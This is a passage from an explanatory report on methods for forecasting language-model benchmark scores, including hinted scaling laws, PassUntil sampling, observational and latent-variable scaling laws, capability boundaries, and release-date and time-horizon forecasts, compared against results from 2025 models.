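The remedy that takes the least compute is to forecast a continuous score, such as the loss on a worked solution. The developer runs the model once over the solution instead of generating answers. Loss keeps improving while accuracy is stuck at zero, but the developer still has to convert it into a pass rate. If all the small models fail, the developer has no nonzero pass rates for fitting the conversion.

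In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Suze van Adrichem, Luke Bailey and colleagues at Stanford tested this approach on Delphi, an openly available scaling ladder from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, the models below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest scored 25.9%. When the team fitted both steps to the smaller models alone, they forecast a score of nearly zero for the largest, an error of 16 to 24 points.

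The team then added eleven outside models that were better at GSM8K than the largest Delphi model. The curve from loss to score now fitted well, but long extrapolations still produced poor final forecasts because small errors in the predicted loss caused large errors in the score. A developer training the world's most capable model would have no stronger models to add.

The loss on one worked solution can also miss an ability that the model has. Many programs can correctly solve the same problem, so a model might solve it while rarely writing that particular solution.

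### Sampling until the model succeeds

Another remedy is to keep the all-or-nothing score and give the model many more attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), using a method they called PassUntil. The model attempts a problem until it has succeeded r times, with a program checking each attempt. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and capped K at a large number, such as 100,000.

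With r that small, the estimates are rough and on average too high. If the true pass rate is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000 when r is 1 and about 2 in 1,000 when r is 2. Apart from any effect of the cap, a developer can remove this bias by setting r to at least 2 and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead.

To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assumed that the probability of a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the loss on every token falls towards zero as the same power of model size N, the losses add up and the pass rate P follows

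P = exp(−c / N^α)

This is like OpenAI's HumanEval formula, but with model size in place of compute. The forecaster plots log(−log P) against log N and extends a straight line.

They trained two series of models, ranging from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on different data, and used the smaller models in each series to forecast the performance of the largest. They made one set of forecasts from the average pass rate and another by fitting each problem separately. For problems that the small models almost never solved, the second method used the loss on a reference answer to estimate the pass rate.

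| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract gives only the first of these results, an error of 0.05% of the true value. The last problem-by-problem forecast, for a test in which the model names a film from a string of emojis, was off by 19%. An error of that size still leaves the forecast useful when the pass rate is so low that an ordinary test would probably record it as zero. But the forecasts covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, at 20 tokens per parameter, used about 2.6 times as much training compute.

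The formula did not fit some tasks. Hu and colleagues tried eight tests in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the pass rate rose faster with size than the straight line predicts. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curve.

Hu and colleagues proved that if a task has many steps that must all go right, and each step follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step limits the model. This counts against the common explanation that sudden jumps happen because hard tasks have many such steps. They suggest that a large model may instead contain several mechanisms for the same task and succeed if any one of them works. A mechanism that is useless in small models but improves quickly with size could then take over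 in larger ones. A forecast fitted only to the small models would reflect the slower-improving mechanism and be too low. This explanation matched the curves they already had, but they did not test it by predicting a larger model's performance.

PassUntil works only on tests where guessing scores zero, and in practice it needs a quick, automatic way to check answers. It can also take many attempts, up to 16.4 million per model on HumanEval's 164 problems with a cap of 100,000 attempts each. That may be affordable for short programs, but van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million. Small models are cheaper to run, but the developer would still have to limit the number of attempts.

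### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models, training them further on examples of the task, instead of changing the number of attempts. The fine-tuned models began to succeed while they were weaker, at a higher pre-training loss, and more examples raised that threshold further. A forecaster can measure this shift and use it to estimate when models will begin to succeed on the ordinary test, where they see only a few examples in the prompt.

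They described the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = b + s × max(L* − L, 0)

L is the model's pre-training loss, b is the score before the ability appears, and s is how steeply the score rises afterwards. L* is the loss at which the rise begins. It depends on n, the number of fine-tuning examples:

L*(n) = c + k(log n)^β

These letters differ from the paper's. The forecaster fits both formulas together to the fine-tuned models' scores, then sets n to the number of examples in the ordinary prompt. This gives a level of loss, which the forecaster can convert to compute with a scaling law.

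For the test, Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, a public model family. They fitted the formulas to partly trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts of L* were within 0.1 nats of the true value. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones.)

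Snell and colleagues also removed the strongest of the 3-billion-parameter copies from the fit to see how early the method would have worked. It could forecast the starting point from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two tests. They acknowledge that a factor of about two to four is far short of the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for tasks its small models could already do.

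They then tried APPS, a set of programming problems that even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 almost never solved. They forecast that models trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from roughly 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta didn't train a Llama 2 of that size. The forecast put the starting point at a loss about 0.15 nats below the largest model's. In the earlier tests, a forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 nats, which on this curve would correspond to a factor of two to three in model size.

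Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, a set of training examples and many short training runs. If the task is dangerous, the developer has to collect examples of it and train models to do it, which is a security risk. The method also forecasts only when the score will start to rise, not how high it will go.

The method assumes that models with the same pre-training loss have the same abilities. Snell and colleagues warn that this may fail for a different architecture, or for models trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different data, began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, measured on the same held-out text. The method correctly forecast which series would succeed first, but it needed fine-tuned models from both. Snell and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning may work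 less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Hinting

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier by degrees. They give the model some help, measured by a hint level H, and see how the score changes as the help increases. At H = 0, the test is the original one. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and H is the fraction shown.
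- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but blanks out a random share, 1 − H, of the words.
- Logit mixing uses a stronger model, called the teacher, to help choose each token. The software adds H times the teacher's raw scores for the possible next tokens to the small model's own.

The first two hints leave out the final answer, so the model can't copy it. With half the words masked, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K. Without hints, scores showed no clear improvement until 10²² FLOP.

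They then fitted one formula to all the scores at once. With x as the logarithm of compute to base 10, it is

S(x, H) = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−z))), where z = β₁x + β₂H + β₃

F is the score weak models get, A is the ceiling, and B is the lower end of the sigmoid. The hint level H and the logarithm of compute enter the formula in the same way, so raising H by one unit has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in compute. The forecaster fits the six parameters to the small models' scores, then puts in the large model's compute and sets H to zero.

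Here is a made-up example with A = 1 and B = F = 0, so that z is simply the log-odds of the score. At H = 0.6, a model with 10¹⁹ FLOP scores 12% and one with 10²⁰ scores 38%. The log-odds rise from −1.99 to −0.49, so β₁ is 1.5. At H = 0.4, the second model scores 11%, or −2.09. Removing 0.2 of a hint has cost it 1.6, so β₂ is 8. Without any hint, its log-odds would be

−0.49 − 0.6 × 8 = −5.29

which is a score of 0.5%, or one question in 200. A model with 10²³ FLOP is three tenfold increases further on, so its log-odds are −5.29 + 3 × 1.5 = −0.79, a score of 31%. The unhinted scores alone could not have supported that forecast. But the forecast assumes that the exchange rate between hints and compute stays constant far outside the measured range, and it is sensitive to the slopes. If β₁ were 1.3, it would drop to 20%.

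On Delphi, logit mixing gave the best results, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and the worked solution in its prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues used only models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP or less, which scored close to zero on the test, to forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. Their hinted forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same small models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOP.

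That accuracy depended on training each model more than once. The team had three seeds at every compute level below the largest and averaged their scores. Across nine forecasts, each fitted to a different number of the smaller models, the mean error was 3.3 points. With only the original seed at each level, it was 10.2 points. The target had one seed, so nobody knows how much its score would vary between seeds.

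The other two hints helped weak models less. Below 10²² FLOP, no Delphi model scored above 12% with truncation, even when the prompt contained the whole worked solution. When the team extrapolated by more than a factor of ten in compute, one method forecast too low and the other too high. The average of the two did well, but their errors might not cancel on another test.

The team also made forecasts for four families of finished models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and Google's Gemma 3. The tests were AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Across these families and Delphi, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts beat the ordinary sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons.

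An ordinary sigmoid is a weak baseline here because scores near zero hardly constrain it. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the largest would score almost 100% on AIME. The largest scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. A fairer comparison is sampling until success, which treats the number of attempts as the hint. This method also generally beat the ordinary sigmoid, but it did worse than the average of truncation and masking.

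Some ways of making a test easier are useless for forecasting. Suppose the software gives the model the answer with probability H. A model that never succeeds unaided will then score H, however close it is to solving the problems. A hint helps the forecaster only if better models make better use of it. Logit mixing failed this check on Qwen2.5, where smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones because the teacher had more influence over their choices. Rescaling the teacher's scores reduced the problem, but the team had tested that correction only on AIME.

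Van Adrichem and colleagues say the main limitation of their forecasting work is the shortage of public scaling ladders. Of the five model families, only Delphi was a ladder trained on a single data recipe, so they can't tell how much of the error comes from their method and how much from differences between the models. Their method also needs a verified worked solution to every problem. For a hacking test, that means a working step-by-step attack on each target. A developer could prepare these for known weaknesses but might not have them for the hardest targets, where a forecast would be most useful.

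They did not try hinting on safety tests or on agents. They suggest that a developer could give an agent a hint by replaying part of a successful run and letting the model finish the task. Tan Yu and colleagues have used a similar method to rank weak models on coding tasks, but a ranking only requires the hints to keep the models in the right order. To forecast a score, the developer would also have to know how much compute each hint is equivalent to.

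## Forecasting across model families from training compute

An outside evaluator usually has no scaling ladder and has to work with finished models from many developers. A single curve from training compute to score fits these models poorly because the developers' training recipes differ so much in efficiency.

### From a table of scores to a forecast

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a way to use all these models at once. They called their formulas observational scaling laws because the forecaster observes existing models instead of training new ones.

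"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" begins with a table of scores for 77 models from 21 families, with a row for each model and a column for each of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and HellaSwag. The models range from general-purpose ones such as Llama 2 to StarCoder, which was trained mainly on code.

They then used principal component analysis to summarise each row's eight scores in a few numbers. This is possible because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so the scores are largely redundant. The method finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first component works as a measure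 of general ability because all its weights are positive, from 0.55 for GSM8K and 0.45 for MMLU down to 0.08 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The second component mainly reflects reasoning and the third programming.

Within each family, they fitted a straight line from compute to each component G:

G = u + v log₁₀(C / 10²¹)

Each family has its own u and v, which together describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. In the twelve families plotted, the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in general ability.

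The last step is a sigmoid from the three components to the score on the target test:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃

Here b and the weights w are the same for every family, so the forecaster can fit them to dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family. The forecaster can also include models such as GPT-4, whose compute is secret, because their components come from their benchmark scores. David Owen had already found that the sigmoid gave the most accurate link between scale and benchmark scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

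### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had classed as emergent. They fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted the scores of stronger models. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that and left GSM8K out of the components, because the forecast would otherwise have been too easy.

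The table shows the typical error on the stronger models in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error. The middle column is for a single sigmoid fitted to compute, ignoring model family.

| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from the components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
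| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The components did much better, but the comparison is uneven. Using them requires the stronger model's scores on other benchmarks, so that model must already exist.

The results seem to hold up on new models. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later without refitting. By September they had reported that the predictions were still accurate for 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

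They also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two benchmarks that require a model to take a series of actions. They held out the top tenth of the models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard, although the held-out models scored more than 10 points above those used to fit the forecasts. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had the largest weight in both forecasts, so programming skill was the best predictor of agent performance. These agent tasks resemble a hacking test more than a quiz does, but each forecast was tested on only one or two models.

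The same approach can forecast the gains from better elicitation. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores from ordinary prompts and another to scores from prompts that showed models how to reason step by step. On those curves, a model as capable as a Llama 2 trained with 10²³ FLOP scores about 7% with ordinary prompts and 19% with step-by-step reasoning. At the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP, the scores are 18% and 64%. Adding the weaker model's 12-point gain to the stronger model's ordinary score would give an estimate of about 30% with reasoning, far below the curve's 64%.

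The evaluator can run the target test on a subset of the public models. For GSM8K, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. Testing fewer models could make an otherwise impossible study affordable when the target is an expensive hacking test.

### Why a new family has to be measured first

To forecast a model before anyone trains it, the evaluator must estimate its components from its compute, which requires u and v for its family. The next table shows how much u and v matter, using the lines that Ruan and colleagues fitted for general ability in four families and their curve for unscrambling words. For simplicity, it ignores the other two components. The last two rows extend Llama 2's line below its smallest model.

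| Family | General ability at 10²³ FLOP | Compute Llama 2 would need to match it | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 22% |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 11% |
| OPT | −0.15 | 3.0 × 10²² | 4% |
| StarCoder | −0.22 | 2.2 × 10²² | 3% |

All four rows assume the same training compute. If a new developer announced a run of 10²³ FLOP, the evaluator could not tell from the announcement which row to use. The developer would first have to release a smaller model, or at least its scores. With a separate u and v, one small model would not be enough, since a line needs two points. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws do not apply directly to pre-training decisions, and they mostly used the laws to predict some scores of finished models from other scores.

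*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from public checkpoints how accuracy tends to develop during training. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoid scaling laws, and it also worked on model families and architectures it had not been trained on. But its inputs include the new model's accuracy so far, so it can't make a forecast until training is under way.

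### Borrowing information from other families

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced the requirement to one measured model per family. They assumed that a few underlying skills determine all the benchmark scores, and that each skill grows with model size N and training tokens D in the same way in every family:

skill = e + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N)(log D)

Only e, the family's efficiency, differs between families. It accounts for everything other than model size and the amount of training data, including data quality and post-training. The forecaster estimates the slopes from all the families together and e from any one model in the new family, then predicts the planned model's skills from its size and amount of training data. A sigmoid, or a more flexible rising curve, converts the skills into scores.

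Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families, using only the smallest model of each test family to predict how the larger ones would score. Sloth often beat the alternatives, including a single compute curve for all families. On some benchmarks, a version with no family term did about as well, so families do not always differ enough to matter. For AgentBench, the researchers had to drop the family term to avoid overfitting. The benchmarks most like dangerous tasks may therefore have too few results to correct for differences in efficiency between families.

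Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds of a score, and that a typical model with 10²² FLOP scores 10%. A new developer's first model, also trained with 10²² FLOP, scores 20%. The developer plans a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. For a typical family, the forecast would be

−2.20 + 2 × 1 = −0.20

in log-odds, a score of 45%. Starting from the measured 20% instead, it is −1.39 + 2 = 0.61, or 65%. But if the log-odds in this particular family rise by only 0.7 for each tenfold increase, the true score will be about 50%, and one measured model cannot reveal that.

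Model families may not all share the same slope. In the lines fitted by Ruan and colleagues, the slope for general ability ranged from 0.13 in OPT to 0.58 in CodeLlama. Part of that spread probably comes from their use of raw scores, which barely change while models do little better than guessing. Sloth reduces that problem by using log-odds, and its last term lets the benefit of size depend on the amount of data, but some of the difference between families could still be real.

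Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, kept the shared slopes but treated each family's efficiency as uncertain. They assumed that efficiencies follow a normal distribution across families, estimated its spread from existing families, and updated their estimate of a particular family's efficiency as its models' scores came in.

In the example above, suppose efficiencies vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, and a single model's score is an equally noisy guide to its family. Before any measurement, the forecast is 45%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 69%. The first model did 0.81 better than a typical one in log-odds, but since noise and real differences are equally likely explanations, the forecaster credits the family with only half of that. The forecast rises to 55%, and the interval narrows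 to between 38% and 71%. (These intervals cover only the uncertainty about efficiency.)

Cai and colleagues fitted their model to 285 language models in 170 families, using four skills. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual scores of the larger models that they held out. The intervals were wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Most of the width came from variation that would remain even if the forecaster knew the fitted numbers exactly.

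They also found that performance in mathematics depended more on the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning depended more on model size. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore have different strengths, depending on how their developers divided it between data and model size.

All the held-out models had smaller relatives in the data. For a family with none, the forecast would depend entirely on the spread among earlier families, and a model trained with a new kind of recipe might fall well outside that spread. Cai and colleagues describe their families as a convenient grouping rather than a random sample of all possible families. They treated a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families, as did Maia Polo and colleagues, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict from one family to another. By that standard, a developer can create a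 new family by changing only the post-training.

### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

When someone is deciding whether a planned model could be dangerous, the best score developers can achieve with its compute may matter more than the typical score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates that best score. Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin and colleagues collected scores for about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and tested roughly 2,000 more. Most were versions of a much smaller number of base models that different people had fine-tuned in different ways, so many shared the same pre-training compute.

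For each test, they fitted a capability boundary, a sigmoid that 98% of models at any given compute should score at or below. The fitting penalised each point a model scored above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point a model scored below it, a ratio that leaves about 2% of models above the curve.

Zhang and colleagues preferred this to the highest score because a single unusual model can determine the maximum. A fine-tuned version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of logic and language puzzles. The next best model built on the same base scored 36%. They did not investigate why, but mention overfitting to the test and leaked answers as possible reasons for such outliers. The choice has a drawback for safety, because a real breakthrough by one developer would also look like an outlier.

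They checked whether a boundary lasts by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods, from mid-2022 to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and measured coverage in the next, meaning the share of new models that scored at or below it. The coverage error is this share minus the intended 98%. Suppose the boundary at some level of compute is a score of 60%, and 200 new models then appear with about that much compute:

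| New models scoring above 60% | Coverage | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +2 points |
| 4 | 98% | 0 |
| 8 | 96% | −2 points |
| 20 | 90% | −8 points |

A negative error, called under-coverage, means that the boundary was too low. The error can never exceed +2 points, but it can be much larger in the negative direction. An error of −2 means that twice as many models as intended scored above the boundary. Coverage also doesn't measure how far above the boundary models score, so eight models above it at 61% give the same result as eight at 95%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported the average penalty from the fit.

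On four of the six tests, the coverage error stayed within 2 points in every period. The scores in this table come from a separate fit that did not divide the data into periods.

| Test | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 70.0% | within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | within 2 points |
| MuSR | 53.5% | within 2 points |
| GPQA | 42.4% | within 2 points |
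| IFEval, following exact instructions | 82.8% | somewhat too low at first |
| MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% | too low |

The absolute coverage error averaged 2.2 points across the six tests and three pairs of periods. A flat boundary that ignored compute had an error of 3.6 points, so knowing the compute reduced this error less than one might expect.

The next period also differed little from the one before. Of the models fine-tuned from the common base models that the paper lists for early 2025, about nine in ten used base models that were already common in the previous period. A boundary can easily hold for three months if people are mostly fine-tuning the same base models.

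Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder check by testing models themselves. These models came out between April 2024 and March 2026, and some used base models that had never been on the leaderboard, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. The best new scores still fell below the old boundaries on most tests, with mathematics again the main exception. This is good evidence that the boundaries for knowledge and puzzles were fairly stable. But all the scores came from the leaderboard's standard testing procedure, and better elicitation might have raised some of them.

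In mathematics, the attainable score kept rising, mostly among models with a lot of compute. In a separate analysis by model size and date, the estimated attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% over the period studied. Some of that increase may come from training on more text, which adds compute without adding parameters. For frontier models, many of them closed, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that scores on MATH Level 5 rose with compute, although scores on a harder subset of GPQA clearly did. An evaluator who knew only a model's training compute would have had little basis for predicting its mathematics score, which is one reason to forecast by release date instead.

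The boundaries were less stable on older tests. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, the attainable scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between the first two periods. By the third period, extra compute brought little or no improvement on any test except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

They also say that a new training recipe or architecture could raise the attainable score without any increase in compute. The old boundary would then show under-coverage in the next period, and the forecaster would have to refit it. Under-coverage is therefore a useful warning sign, but it appears only after people have built and tested enough of the new models, because a few unusually capable ones would hardly change the coverage percentage.

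Zhang and colleagues also avoided extrapolation in these period-to-period tests by scoring each boundary only where the compute ranges of the two periods overlapped. If the earlier models went up to 10²⁴ FLOP and a later one used 10²⁵, they left the later one out. Their results therefore show how well a boundary holds for new models within the earlier compute range. A developer planning the largest training run so far would have to rely on the part of the curve beyond that range, where Zhang and colleagues did not measure coverage.

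## Forecasting from release dates

When training compute is secret, forecasters can use release dates instead, as Pimpale and colleagues did in forecasts published in February 2025. They studied agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task over many steps. They tried to forecast the frontier, the best score any model would have reached by a given date, because the most capable models are the most likely to bring new risks.

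### From date to rating to score

The method uses a straight line to predict a general rating R from the release date t, and then a sigmoid to turn the rating into a test score S:

R = c + dt

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f + gR)))

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The site converts these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

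Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the sigmoid to all models because they expected weak and strong ones to follow the same curve from rating to score.

Suppose the best model in January 2025 has a rating of 1300 and scores 25% on a hacking test, which is −1.10 in log-odds. If the top rating rises by 100 points a year and each point adds 0.013 to the log-odds, the best model in January 2026 will have log-odds of

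−1.10 + 100 × 0.013 = 0.20

which is a score of 55%. If the top rating rises by 130 points instead, the forecast is 64%.

Elo ratings have no ceiling, so they keep rising after models have mastered the older tests. But a rating only compares a model with the others on the site, and users' preferences imperfectly reflect how well a model works as an agent. In the data that Pimpale and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same rating, 1285 and 1284, but GPT-4o scored 21% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, and Claude scored 33%. A sigmoid fitted to ratings predicts nearly the same score for both models, so it must miss at least one of their actual scores by six percentage points or more.

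### How the method did on past models

Pimpale and colleagues backtested each method on 38 models with scores on six tests, including GPQA and MATH Level 5. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models, so 0.082 means a typical error of about eight points out of 100. The first principal component is the measure of general ability that Ruan and colleagues extracted from benchmark scores.

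| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release dates gave better forecasts than compute when the method first estimated a measure of general ability, but slightly worse ones when it predicted the score directly. Each group had few frontier models, so a handful of unusual results could have changed the order. For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo as the measure of general ability, because nearly every frontier model has an Elo rating and many lack the benchmark scores needed for the principal component.

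Release dates are useful only for forecasting the frontier. A sigmoid fitted from date to score for all the models had an error of 0.146, compared with 0.102 for compute, probably because developers keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones. Some backtest periods were also as short as two months, which is weak support for a forecast almost a year ahead.

### The forecasts for January 2026

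Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. They gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or two million tokens. They based the low-elicitation forecasts on these runs. For the high-elicitation forecasts, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where other teams had put more work into the tools and prompts.

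They also forecast scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching a human expert's solution. The earlier scores came from METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own. METR had put little effort into elicitation, so there was no high-elicitation forecast.

The outcomes in the table are the best results reported by the end of 2025, taken from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. That article reviews a survey in which 421 people made their own forecasts.

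| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Median in the survey | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored the 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The high-elicitation forecast, which is the fair comparison, was six points too high. The sigmoid's ceiling of 100% may be part of the reason. In Epoch AI's runs, all the models together had solved only 87% of the problems, so the forecast required one model to do as well as all of them combined. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, also overestimated progress on this test, predicting 85% by mid-2025,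 when the best actual score was 74.5%.

None of this tests the 54% forecast. Testing it would require running a model from around January 2026 in the original simple set-up, with the same limits on messages and tokens.

On Cybench, the high-elicitation forecast was 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82%, a gap of 16 points or about six tasks. Anthropic's system card gives the 82% as an average over single attempts at 39 of the 40 tasks, so the score is not based on the best of many attempts at each task. Anthropic did supply standard hacking tools, which makes the high-elicitation forecast the closer comparison. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 60%, so a forecaster who checked before Opus 4.5 came out would have seen no sign that 66% was too low.

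The RE-Bench comparison is the least reliable. The 1.13 is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a budget of 16 two-hour attempts at each problem, with the best attempt counted on all but one problem. Pimpale and colleagues did not know in detail how METR had produced the scores behind their forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at most 0.51 in their data but 0.61 in the survey's starting figures, so the difference in set-up may add about 0.1 to a score. Subtracting 0.1 from 1.13 leaves 1.03, which is still well above 0.73. But extra attempts could help a stronger model more, and the two missing problems could move the average either way. The forecast was probably too low, but these figures don't show by how much.

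Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when the best model would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro's result, published in November 2025, falls inside that interval, but the interval is so wide that almost any plausible outcome would too.

### Whether inference compute explains the misses

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might bring faster progress than they forecast. In their summary of the work, they said this applied even to their high-elicitation forecasts.

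The Cybench and RE-Bench results fit the warning, unlike the SWE-bench Verified result, but they don't show that inference compute was the cause. Claude Opus 4.5 may have improved on the 2024 models through better pre-training, more reinforcement learning or better tools, as well as through longer reasoning. On Cybench, repeated attempts can't explain the result, but longer reasoning within one attempt could. On RE-Bench, Google's 16 attempts are a use of inference compute, and the older scores may have come from a smaller budget.

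A proper test would run the newer models with the old limits, then raise the limits in steps. If the scores stayed near the forecasts until the limits rose, the extra inference compute would be the likely reason for the higher scores. If the newer models beat the forecasts even with the old limits, the cause would more likely be how developers trained them.

### The length of tasks that models can do

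A test score becomes useless for tracking progress once models get close to full marks. METR instead estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

To find a model's time horizon, METR runs it several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With h as the human time and p as the model's chance of success, the curve has the form

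ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ h

At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). METR then fits an exponential trend to the best models' horizons over time:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

where T is the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three values of T, depending on where the fit starts. It is 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

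Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours, in the same results. The table extends it at each rate.

| Doubling time | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 10 hours | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 131 days | 14 hours | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 89 days | 22 hours | 93 hours | about 1,600 hours |

The two-year forecasts range from less than two working weeks to about 40 working weeks, at 40 hours per week. The forecasts from the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of about 23, although both rates come from the same organisation's data.

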